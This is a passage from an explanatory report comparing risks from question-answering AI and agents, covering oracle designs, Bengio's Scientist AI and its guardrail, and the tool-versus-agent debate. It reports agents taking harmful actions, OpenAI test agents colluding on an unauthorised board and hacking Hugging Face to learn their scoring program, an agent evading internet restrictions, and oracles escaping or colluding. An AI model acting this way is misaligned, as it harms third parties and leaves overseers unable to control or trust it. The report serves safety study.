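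### Risks that remain when a system only answers

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides the risks of AI by cause. Misuse happens when people deliberately use an AI system to do harm. Misalignment happens when the system pursues something its makers didn't intend. Systemic risks come from how AI changes institutions and societies, even if no single system misbehaves. Building a system without goals would address much of the misalignment risk but far less of the misuse and systemic risks.

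| Risk | Pure reasoner | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A person has to carry out the instructions | The system can do part of the work |
| Harmful plan | Harm follows if people adopt it | Harm can come before anyone has read the plan |
| Honest error | A reader may notice it | The error can become an action at once |
| Persuasion | It can supply arguments to anyone who asks | It can also choose whom to contact and try again |
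| Resisting correction | It has no reason to | Almost any goal can provide one |

Misuse is a serious risk for a pure reasoner because it gives correct answers to anyone who asks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much AI answers help people with little laboratory experience complete biology tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had to rely on the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

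The trial gives some reassurance about the models it tested. Laboratory work takes manual skill as well as knowledge of the right steps, and a written answer can't supply that skill. But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI. It also provides little evidence about people who already have laboratory training, or about the much stronger models available by late 2026.

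A system confined to text would still have a powerful way to affect the world, because it could persuade people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

These results show what AI can do when persuasion is the task. A pure reasoner wouldn't set itself that task, but a fundraiser could ask it which message would bring in the most money. If it answered correctly, that message would be just as persuasive as one from a system that wanted the donations. A political campaign could likewise ask for the most effective falsehood.

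Honest errors are also still a risk. DeepSeek V3 probably made one when it recommended tuberculosis treatment too readily in the Hong Kong study. An infection-control nurse can make the same mistake, but if 500 hospitals ask the same model the same question, they may all get the same wrong answer on the same day. Staff may also stop checking a system that they have found right for months. Grey and Segerie count growing human dependence on AI among the systemic risks, and a very reliable oracle could encourage it more than an unreliable one.

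### What agents do with ordinary instructions

Agents can cause harm without seeking power or disobeying anyone. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents that operate a desktop computer for "blind goal-directedness", a tendency to pursue the user's request whether or not it is safe, possible or sensible. The table gives some examples from the paper.

| What the user asked for | What the agent pursued | What could result |
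|---|---|---|
| Run the script that tidies a folder, which contains two scripts | Running one of them, chosen by its name | It deleted every file |
| Post the contents of a text file as a comment | Copying the text, whatever it contained | It posted a violent threat |
| Share the agenda notes with colleagues | Sending the whole document | Colleagues received the user's private notes |
| Set aside 20,000 GB on a disk that is far too small | Trying other methods after the first one failed | The computer sometimes would no longer start |

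The researchers gave 90 such tasks to nine models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's o4-mini, also one of the nine, judged whether each agent showed blind goal-directedness and whether it completed the harmful action. On average, the agents showed blind goal-directedness in 80.8% of tasks and completed the harmful action in 41.3%. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate of blind goal-directedness (63.3%) and DeepSeek-R1 the highest (95.5%). Telling the agents to consider the context or to reflect before acting reduced the risk, but it remained substantial.

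These percentages don't measure how often agents fail in normal use, because the researchers refined the tasks until they reliably produced the behaviour. The AI judge may also have been slightly too strict. In a check of 48 runs, it flagged every case that human reviewers identified, but about one in eleven of its flags was a false alarm. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier.

The study does show that when models can act, a more capable one is more dangerous than a less capable one with the same harmful tendency. Llama 3.2, a small model, showed the tendency in 88.8% of tasks but completed the harmful action in only 17.7%, often because it wasn't capable enough to finish. GPT-5 showed the tendency slightly less often, in 85.5% of tasks, but completed the harmful action in 45.5%.

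Shayegani and colleagues say that an agent would refuse to post the threat if the text were in the user's instruction, but posts it when it finds the text in a file. This compares two ways of giving a task to an agent, so it doesn't show how the same model would behave as a chatbot. An earlier study, *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar and colleagues, 2024), found that models which refused harmful requests in a chat would attempt them when operating a web browser. Companies had apparently trained the models to refuse in conversation, and the training did not carry over well to actions. The models are now old, and the study tested whether they obeyed harmful requests, not whether they pursued goals that nobody requested.

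### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's pause

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, and nobody had asked them to attack a real company. Between 11 and 13 July, a large group of them broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

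METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, reported in an independent investigation published in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring program worked, which METR thought was a better explanation than an attempt to steal the answers.

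On this account, the agents sought information about the scoring program because it would help them get a high score, so the incident is a case of an instrumental subgoal that led to harm. It gives little sign that the agents wanted power for its own sake or were trying to preserve themselves. Levine says that another AI agent supplied the goal of hacking the site. A goal can spread from one agent to hundreds of others, a risk that a single oracle answering one question at a time doesn't have.

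Evidence about the agents' motives comes largely from their own words. Levine notes that the investigators relied on transcripts in which the agents reasoned in readable text about how to carry out the attack. The reasons an agent writes down may not be the ones that determined its behaviour. Levine adds that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down, so a similar incident with those models might leave much less evidence.

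In September OpenAI said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. News reports differ about the cause. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got past a restriction on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

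OpenAI singled out tool use in the pause, so it evidently regarded its models' means of acting as a large part of the immediate danger. That fits Bengio and colleagues' view that removing a system's means of acting removes most of the risk of losing control of it. But OpenAI made the decision in a hurry, and taking away tools is also the quickest precaution when nobody yet knows what is wrong with a model.

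### The missing comparison

None of this evidence measures how much safer the same models would have been if they could only answer questions. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had tools, could communicate with one another, were working on hacking tasks, and had probably been rewarded for results in training. We can't tell from the incident which of these differences from a pure reasoner mattered most. A model with the same training but no tools might have been harmless, or it might have given its operators misleading advice.

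The known incidents also don't show how often agents cause harm, because companies run enormous numbers of agents and most runs never make the news. Harm from answers is harder to see, because when somebody follows bad advice, the records usually show only what that person did. If a nurse gives the wrong drug after consulting a chatbot, the hospital may never connect the mistake to the chatbot. Agents may therefore look more harmful than systems that only answer questions, partly because harm from agents is easier to trace.

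Researchers could make a fairer comparison with the tasks that Shayegani and colleagues designed. They could give one model the folder with two scripts and let it act, then give a copy of the model the same folder and ask what the user should do. A volunteer would decide whether to follow the advice. Suppose following the advice would cause harm in 41% of tasks, the same rate as the actions. That rate would fall to about 21% if the volunteers caught half of the bad advice, but if they approved everything, confining the model to answers would not have reduced the harm. The result would depend heavily on how busy the volunteers were and how much they already trusted the model.

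Such a test would be harder to design for the Hugging Face incident. Text-only versions of those agents would have needed people to pass on 70,000 messages and carry out every step of the attack, and somebody would almost certainly have objected. But a person who wanted to attack the site could have asked the same models for help and carried out the steps themselves.

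## Designs for a reasoner without goals

To make a model a pure reasoner, developers must both take away its tools and train it so that the effects of its answers can't increase its reward. Two early designs try to do this by changing when the system is rewarded. Scientist AI, a more recent design, gives no reward for anything that happens after the system answers and trains it only to explain existing evidence.

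### Scoring answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make the pessimistic assumption that an oracle is an extremely intelligent agent that would get the highest possible reward for escaping. They also assume that at least one of its possible answers would lead its users to release it. An ordinary oracle of this kind would always give such an answer, but their *counterfactual oracle* has no reason to.

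Once the oracle has written its answer, chance decides what happens next. Usually the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally nobody ever reads it. Instead, a program stores the answer, waits to see how things turn out, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

- o is the oracle's answer, such as a forecast of next month's infections.
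- F is what the figure turns out to be.
- S is a score that is highest on average when the oracle reports its honest expectation. A common choice is −(F − o)².
- I is 1 if the answer stayed hidden and 0 if people read it.

An answer can persuade someone to release the oracle only if someone reads it, and by then the oracle has already received a reward of zero.

The design also solves the problem of the hospital manager whose reaction to a forecast made it come true. When the forecast for ward 6 stays hidden, she can't react to it, and the chance of a missed target stays at 40%. A forecast of 99% then has an average penalty of 3.99 bits, far more than the penalty for the honest forecast of 40%, so the oracle can't lower its penalty by alarming her.

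Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was public, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from hidden forecasts. Its error on those fell to zero, but its public forecasts stayed wrong. If a company would have made 6 without a public forecast, the network would forecast 6 and the company would then make 7.8, whereas a public forecast of 10.5 would have come true.

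The oracle therefore describes a world in which nobody has read its answer. This is a drawback for an investor, but it can be an advantage for someone who wants a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want to use the prediction to keep it from coming true.

The counterfactual oracle also learns slowly. If one answer in 50 stays hidden, the hospital can score only that one, and it has to manage without it. Staff can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then forecast a world in which they read the second one's answer. The checking program also needs an outcome to compare with the hidden answer, so if the question is about a new treatment, the hospital must try the treatment without seeing the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers go unread only in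 the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so real users always get a reply.

The counterfactual oracle is still an agent, and the design only controls what rewards it can get. If it had learned to value escape for its own sake, a reward of zero wouldn't deter it. It could also get a high reward for a false answer if it fooled the checking program.

### Rewarding only the current answer

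*Myopic training* rewards each answer on its own and ignores whatever the system earns later. Suppose an oracle answers one question on Monday and another on Tuesday, each worth up to 1 point. An honest answer on Monday leads the manager to ask a hard question on Tuesday, while a slightly misleading answer leads her to ask an easy one.

| Monday's answer | Monday's score | Tuesday's score | Total |
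|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| Misleading | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.65 |

Training on the total score favours the misleading answer, while myopic training favours the honest one because only Monday's score affects how the system learns to answer on Monday.

Armstrong and O'Rourke impose a similar condition on their other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, which can only choose from a list of answers that its makers believe to be safe. Its reward must not depend on a series of answers, or it could give several that are harmless individually but dangerous together. Using two oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose the makers trust any five-bit message, which allows 32 possible answers, but need to choose among 1,024. If they ask two oracles for five bits each, they get a ten-bit message that nobody has judged safe. To prevent collusion, they would have to score the first oracle's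 half and shut that oracle down before asking the second for its half.

A system trained myopically can't learn from delayed results. On the playground slide in Legg and Hutter's example, it would rest at the bottom forever, because climbing brings no reward until the next round. A user can still ask for a complete plan in one answer, but somebody then has to score the plan before seeing how it works out.

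Myopic training also doesn't help with effects that an answer has before it is scored. If an oracle names the share that will rise most this week and is scored on Friday, its answer may push up the price before then. The problem disappears when a program can score the answer immediately against a stored one. Even then, training that ignores later rewards doesn't guarantee a network that ignores the future, since the network could develop an inner optimiser with its own goal.

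### How Scientist AI separates claims from facts

Both earlier designs try to make an agent harmless. Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, and his colleagues instead want to train a system that is unlikely to develop preferences at all. The design dates from 2025, and a 2026 paper adds a formal argument for its safety. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in an interview that the approach changes only the training objective and how developers process the data.

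The process starts by rewriting every record in the training data as either a fact or a *communication act*, which states that a particular source said something on a particular date. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven statements count as observed facts.

| Source | Record | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A thermometer reading | The patient's temperature at noon was 38.9°C | Fact |
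| A manager's email | The manager of ward 6 wrote on 3 March that the new lock solution works | Communication act |
| A greeting on a forum | A forum user wrote "Hello!" | Communication act |

An ordinary language model trained on the manager's email learns to write like her, and may pick up her aims too. Scientist AI instead treats the email as an event to explain, and her aims may be part of the explanation, just as a fever may help explain a thermometer reading.

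The *Predictor*, a neural network, then learns to estimate how probable a statement is, given all these records. Its target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that results from starting with an initial estimate, called the prior, and adjusting it for the evidence. Suppose the lock solution has a 50% chance of working. A manager would praise it with probability 80% if it worked, and with probability 40% if it didn't, perhaps because she likes the supplier. After one email of praise, the probability that it works is

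(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 67%.

After three independent emails, the chance that the solution works is 89%. If all three managers copied the same brochure, the second and third emails add nothing and the chance stays at 67%, so it matters that the records keep track of sources. The Predictor can also distinguish whether the solution works from whether a fourth manager will praise it, which an imitator might confuse. After three independent emails, the chance that a fourth manager will praise it is 76%.

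The full calculation would cover every theory that might explain the data and give simpler theories a higher prior. Nobody can carry that out, so the network approximates it.

For hard questions, a second trained model called the *Explainer* proposes intermediate statements, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. If the question is whether infections on ward 6 will fall, the Explainer might propose "the solution works and the nurses are using it". If the Predictor gives that statement a 40% chance, and estimates a 90% chance that infections will fall if it is true and a 30% chance if it is false, the answer is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 54%. In practice the system averages over several sets of statements. A reader can inspect the statements as she would a sketch of a proof.

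Whenever somebody is recorded as claiming X, the Explainer must also consider the statement "X is true". Otherwise the Predictor would get little practice at judging truth in fields where nearly all the evidence is what people say.

### When the guardrail withholds an answer

Before the system releases an answer, a *guardrail* uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer and if it gives no answer. It converts each probability p to *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold amount, the system withholds it.

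The change in log-odds is sensitive to anything that multiplies a small risk. If the threshold is 0.5, the guardrail would withhold an answer that raised the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, because the log-odds would increase by about 0.70. It would allow an answer that raised the chance from 50% to 51%, which would increase them by only 0.04.

In the comparison, silence counts as the safe option. That is usually reasonable for a research assistant, but less so for a system that tells a nurse whether a patient needs urgent treatment. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need separate analysis.

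### What consequence-invariant training forbids

The guardrail takes consequences into account, but the Predictor's training must not select for them. Under *consequence-invariant training*, the training objective, the updates to the network and the choice between saved versions must not favour or penalise a Predictor because of the consequences of releasing its answers. This applies to actual consequences and to those the makers predict or want.

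LawZero could therefore choose between two versions by testing them on last March's infection records, but not by comparing how many infections their users had after release or how often their published forecasts came true. A company that withdrew its less accurate forecaster after a year on the market would break the rule, even if nobody there thought of the decision as training.

The Predictor may still learn to answer questions about consequences, including the consequences of its own answers. In the earlier example of bank runs, forecasts of 20% and 97% would each be accurate if published. The Predictor can report this. Ordinary code outside it then chooses which forecast to publish, using a rule that people have written and checked, such as preferring the forecast with less predicted harm. Later events may also enter the data for a new training run as ordinary observations.

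Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. Take any relabelling σ of possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves the prior probabilities. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such relabelling,

ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

Here Qₜ is the Predictor after t steps of training, σQₜ is the same Predictor with the futures relabelled, and ν gives the probability that training moves from one Predictor to the next. Suppose a training rule favours Predictors whose release makes a fair coin land heads. If we swapped the labels "heads" and "tails", the rule would have to favour different Predictors, so it fails the test.

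In the paper's example, a number starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time, and published forecasts influence the direction. A Predictor with the required symmetry can't steer the number to +5 from both sides of zero, because any pull towards +5 on one side comes with an equal pull towards −5 on the other. The symmetry excludes many kinds of steering but not all. The Predictor could still steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image.

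Partly trained Predictors make lopsided errors, so Bengio and colleagues require symmetry only of the training process, not of every Predictor it produces along the way. They acknowledge that outsiders would find this symmetry hard to check, and that the exact relation between the plain rule and the mathematical one is still an open question.

### The safety bound

The theorem in the 2026 paper concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor by accident. A Predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers, with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than the makers' limit, compared with a system that never answers. The bound is

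probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The definitions of the two terms rely on sorting all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training loss, which measures how far each Predictor is from the honest posterior.

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share of a band.

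The proof bounds the dangerous share in each band. That share is at most R_shell before training, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, so it is at most C_bad × R_shell afterward. The overall probability is an average across the bands, so it can't exceed C_bad × R_shell either.

With some invented values, the bound works out as follows.

| Dangerous share before training | Increase from training | Bound |
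|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1,000 times | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 100 million times | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in a billion | 10 billion times | 10, which rules nothing out |

Everything depends on the size of the two terms. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small, but they say nobody can compute either directly in practice.

### Whether dangerous Predictors are rare

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to severely harm 100 users, the Predictor might have to approve a bad reply on 100 critical occasions for each user, or 10,000 times in all. If 1% of Predictors would make any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all of them.

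Bengio and colleagues present this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent. But the figure itself depends heavily on independence. Suppose a single misunderstanding, such as taking a certain kind of flattery to be harmless, caused all 10,000 errors. If 1% of Predictors had it, 1 in 100 would be dangerous. Errors with a common cause are quite plausible, because neural networks use the same internal features to answer many questions, which is part of why they can handle new questions. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues accept that the rarity argument can fail if harmful errors coincide with common ways for Predictors to differ.

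Training should correct some of these misunderstandings, because the design requires it to give substantial weight to questions about harm. This helps most when the data contain enough evidence to show that the flattery is harmful.

The case for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training has no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. Such accidents are hard to rule out because, among networks with equal loss, training may find well-organised ones far more often than random sampling would, and these may be better able to make a coordinated pattern of errors.

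Experiments could refute the argument more easily than confirm it. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one narrow band would be evidence against a small R_shell. But if LawZero trained 1,000 Predictors separately and found none that were dangerous, that would show with 95% confidence only that the chance of training a dangerous one is below about 0.3%. Supporting a bound of one in a million would take about three million runs without a dangerous Predictor, and the testers would have to be able to recognise one.

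The paper also has a fallback argument that uses neither term. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the honest posterior, so if the honest posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the Predictor eventually will be too. But even honest answers that each pass the guardrail could add up to a large risk. If each answer added 0.01 to the log-odds of harm, and the increases accumulated, 500 answers would raise the chance of harm from 1% to about 60%. Bengio and colleagues say developers must check or assume that this doesn't happen in a given use.

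### Whether the Predictor would learn what is true

Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting step must achieve but give no algorithm for it. Some cases are easy. When the Flat Earth Society says that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the system records only that the society said so. A temperature that a nurse typed into a patient's notes is harder to classify, because it is both a measurement and her report of one. If the system records it as a fact, it will treat any typing error as an accurate measurement. The design treats doubtful cases as communication acts, which is cautious but leaves fewer facts to learn from.

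The Predictor must also learn that "X is true" means something different from "people say X", even in fields where it has only seen claims. Bengio and colleagues expect this to happen because one fact can explain thousands of claims. If a drug lowers fevers, that fact explains what doctors, patients and textbooks say about it, and a theory that includes the fact is simpler than one that explains each remark separately. They describe this expectation as a premise that developers need to test.

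An experiment in Krestnikov (2026), *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, gives a reason for caution. Krestnikov trained small language models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the share of probability a model gave to the correct solution, against all the wrong ones his program could have generated. A model that only copied the frequencies in its data would score 50%.

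A model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% when the wrong solutions contained random errors. It scored 48.8% when they all followed one consistent false rule, so in the second case it did not favor the truth. It scored 55.6% with a different false rule that affected only one step of each solution, and Krestnikov has not measured what caused the difference.

Krestnikov tested ordinary text predictors rather than Scientist AI. They had no labels for sources and no separate statements about what is true. He had suspected that models favour correct solutions because these take less information to describe, but neither of his two experiments on that idea supported it. He did find that training doesn't reliably filter out an error that follows a consistent rule. So if every textbook repeats the same error, the Predictor may need a measurement that contradicts it.

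The 2026 paper reports no experiments on the design but suggests some. One is to check whether the Predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrased or translated versions of a question. Another is to fine-tune an existing language model on rewritten data and compare it with other models. The fine-tuned model would provide only partial evidence, because the full design starts from a new network to avoid the human drives that an existing model may have learned. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, describes the paper's contribution as a mathematical framework.

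### What the guarantee leaves out

A network might represent information internally that it never reports, and researchers call the problem of extracting it *eliciting latent knowledge*. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer has to put its reasoning into sentences, and that training penalises explanations that don't fit the final answer. They admit this is only a partial solution, because some internal beliefs may be impossible to put into words. A hidden optimiser could also give sensible explanations most of the time. To do serious harm, it would need a coordinated pattern of errors, so the safety argument again depends on how rare such patterns are.

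*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* summarizes a talk by Bengio (2025) as expressing the hope that the system won't lie, though it may withhold knowledge. The 2026 paper supports the weaker claim that confident mistakes become rarer as training continues. In a confident mistake, the Predictor is, say, more than 95% sure of a statement to which the honest posterior gives less than 90%. The claim depends on the paper's assumption that the Predictor converges on the posterior, and some confident mistakes may remain after any finite amount of training.

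The guarantee also doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or people who use correct answers to do harm. It applies to a single Predictor, and it is an open question whether it would hold for several interacting Predictors.

Agents built on the Predictor are outside it too. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a scaffold proposes installing a software patch and the Predictor forecasts the likely consequences. The paper treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, Bengio has since extended the design and believes the same Predictor can support a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Wiblin adds that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice.

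*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the 2025 version, raises a related problem. If someone asks how to cure cancer, the system might correctly answer with steps that include building an AI agent to do it. The guardrail could withhold that answer, but only if the Predictor predicts what the agent might do and the guardrail's definition of harm covers it. Bengio and colleagues leave people to decide what counts as harm, and call this an important and very difficult question.

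### Learning causes without acting

The same post argues that a system which never acts can't learn what causes what. Suppose wards that use the new lock solution have more infections than wards that don't. The solution might be harmful, or the hospital might have given it to the wards with the sickest patients. Collecting more records of the same kind won't reveal which explanation is right, but assigning the solution to wards at random could.

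A commenter replied that a system can make useful assumptions, such as that causes come before effects and that people are usually right when they say one thing causes another. The post's author answered that this would make the system an index of human knowledge, not a scientist.

The objection is correct about purely observational data, but human records also include many experiments. If a hospital has already run a randomised trial of the lock solution, the Predictor can learn as much from the results as the hospital's staff can. Bengio and colleagues have new experiments run outside the Predictor. People, or code with explicit rules, can run a trial and add the results to the evidence, as long as nobody trains the Predictor to bring about particular results. For a treatment that nobody has tried, the Predictor could identify the most informative trial, but someone would have to run it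 before the Predictor could use the results.

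## Whether systems without agency can compete

Even if LawZero or someone else builds a safe pure reasoner, people may not want to use it. A hospital whose staff approve every order could fall behind one whose system places the orders itself. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents are faster and cheaper to use than tools and reason better.

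### The cost of waiting for a person

The economic half of the argument relies on Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up a growing share of the time. In Gwern's example, a person overseeing a share-trading program accounts for half the time each decision takes, so the firm can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, however fast the program becomes.

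The cost of keeping the person rises as the AI improves. Suppose someone needs 10 minutes to check each piece of work.

| AI's working time | Total time with the check | Speed-up from removing the check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 2 times |
| 1 minute | 11 minutes | 11 times |
| 6 seconds | 10.1 minutes | 101 times |

The person may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, players were increasingly losing because of their own mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

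Genewein and colleagues also expect economic pressure towards autonomy, because human feedback is slow and expensive. They think superhuman performance is possible without agency, but they expect that the systems with the most impact will probably be fully autonomous agents.

The pressure to use agents varies from job to job. If a trial of a new lock solution takes 90 days and a manager takes one day to approve it, removing her saves about 1% of the time. The pressure also depends on how common and expensive mistakes are. Suppose checking an order costs $5, a wrong order costs $2,000, and the checker catches half of the wrong ones. The check is worth doing if 2% of orders are wrong, because it saves $20 on average, but not if 0.2% are wrong, because it then saves only $2. A company that doesn't pay for the harm its mistakes cause will drop the check sooner than it should. Gwern accepts that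 regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but doesn't expect the pressure to go away.

### Choosing what to look at next

The technical half of the argument is that choosing which data to gather, which computation to run or which experiment to try is an action, and a system that learns to choose well will learn more from the same amount of work.

For example, a hospital laboratory might have 1,024 strengths of a disinfectant and want the weakest one that kills a particular bacterium. It knows that the strongest works, and each overnight test shows whether one other strength does. To be sure of finding the answer, the laboratory needs 1,023 tests if it has to plan them all in advance, but only ten if it can use each result to choose the next test. It starts with strength 512. If that works, the answer is from 1 to 512, and if it doesn't, the answer is from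 513 to 1,024. That leaves 512 candidates, and each further test halves the number. If the laboratory had only ten old records of strengths picked at random, about 170 candidates would remain on average.

Locating a threshold to within a fraction ε of the range takes about 1/ε examples if the learner can't choose them, and about log₂(1/ε) if it can. For an accuracy of one in a million, that is about a million examples versus about 20. Gwern takes this result from a 2010 survey by Settles and notes that it holds for a toy problem. Gains in ordinary statistical experiments are smaller, though Gwern says they can reach 50% or more.

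Data that other people collected can also have gaps. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so their records contain few examples of what happens after one. Random data may be no better. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, and a system can't learn to grip from records that contain no successes. An arm that repeats and varies its best attempts will learn to grip much sooner. Gwern also cites AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which reached professional level by learning to predict human moves and superhuman level by playing against itself.

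Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer, so it can match the tool where actions don't help and beat it where they do. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough experience to learn when to act. The proof also compares only performance at the task, so an agent could match a pure reasoner at forecasting a hospital's infections and still do other things the hospital doesn't want.

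### Which choices need an agent

Gwern makes a convincing case that choosing helps, but counts very different things as actions.

| Choice | Example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of the input to concentrate on | The attention mechanism in language models | Numbers inside the network |
| How long to compute | More steps for harder questions | Use of computing time |
| Which stored examples to train on | Picking the ones the network gets wrong | The network's settings |
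| How to design the network | An automatic search through designs | The next network |
| Which new data to gather | Running an experiment | The world outside |

Language models use attention even when they only answer questions, so such choices don't make a system an agent in the narrow sense. A pure reasoner could make every choice in the table except the last, as long as its makers fix its computing budget and judge the choices by accuracy on stored evidence.

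A pure reasoner could suggest what new data to collect. A laboratory technician could ask it which strength of disinfectant to test next, and would have to ask only ten times. Each test takes a night, so the minute she spends reading the answer adds little delay. However, Gwern also recommends rewarding systems when users find their answers useful. That would break the rule of consequence-invariant training, because it selects answers for their effects on people.

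The technical argument applies best to tasks that need thousands of quick interactions with the outside world, such as learning to control a robot arm. Nobody could approve each movement, and records of other arms may not contain the movements this one needs to try.

### Putting the choices in ordinary code

Bengio and colleagues propose in their 2026 paper that any agency a system needs should go into code that people can read and audit, with the Predictor checking what the code does. For the disinfectant, the code could be:

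```
repeat until one strength is left:
    for each strength:
        p[strength] = ask_predictor("Will this strength work?", results)
    results.add(test(the strength with p closest to 50%))
```

The Predictor only estimates probabilities, and the code does the searching. If the Predictor has no information about the disinfectant, it gives the middle strength a 50% chance, so the code runs the same halving search as before. If the Predictor has learned some chemistry, the code can start nearer the answer and will probably need fewer than ten tests. The laboratory therefore benefits from choosing its data, although the model has no preference about the result.

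The design has disadvantages that a competitor could avoid. Its makers can't select Predictors by how well their released answers turn out, while a rival company can train on that information. Checking each answer for harm and averaging over several explanations also take extra computing. Without experiments on the full design, nobody knows how much performance it would lose. The code would also need its own safety case, because the guarantee covers only the Predictor.

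### Many services in place of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes another alternative to a single powerful agent, *comprehensive AI services*. Many systems would each do a bounded task, and together they could do whatever an AGI could, including developing new services. A hospital might have one service that forecasts infections, another that drafts the staff rota and a third that checks the draft for mistakes. None of them would need to pursue lower infection rates as a long-term goal.

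Drexler also addresses the problem of slow human approval. He says people can guide and monitor an automated research programme without taking part in the work or approving every step, so they needn't slow it down much. He thinks this works for basic research but says that automating work that acts on the world brings different risks. He also argues that competition gives organisations little reason to hand over strategic decisions. A hospital decides whether to open a new ward perhaps once in several years, so it would gain almost nothing by making that decision in a second.

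But somebody has to coordinate the services. An investor who just wants more money may prefer one agent she can tell to earn it. If each service's output automatically triggers the next service, the whole collection may also steer towards an outcome even though no single service does. Drexler acknowledges in his report that researchers need to study how to avoid such agent-like behaviour.

### How the early predictions turned out

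| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2012: AGI will probably work as a tool | Early language models mostly did, but developers then built agents |
| Gwern, 2016: users will prefer agents | Developers moved towards agents once models could do the work |
| Gwern, 2016: agents will also reason better | Partly right. Models gained broad knowledge by predicting text, and later reasoned better after reinforcement learning |
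| Drexler, 2019: general ability will come from many specialised services | One model now provides many services, though developers also combine models with other software |

OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report. By 2023, a later model, GPT-4, could translate, write code and answer medical questions, but it did little unless somebody asked. This surprised some people who had expected a system to need agency before it could become so general. It also surprised Drexler, who had expected a separate system for each service.

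Drexler checked his report against these events in a later post, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*. He found support for his view that systems can learn a great deal without acting or striving. But he conceded that general agents now looked easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them. He also warned that some prompts can lead a language model without goals to play the part of an agent and so become one.

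Gwern's economic prediction has held up well, since developers did build agents. In early 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, which does multi-step research on the internet, and by July 2026 the company was running the large groups of agents involved in the Hugging Face incident.

The technical prediction is harder to judge. Language models acquired most of their general knowledge from text that people had already written, without having to choose experiments. The revised version of Gwern's essay describes reinforcement learning as a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. That fits how developers trained these models, first on text and then with reinforcement learning.

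### Evidence from mathematics and biology

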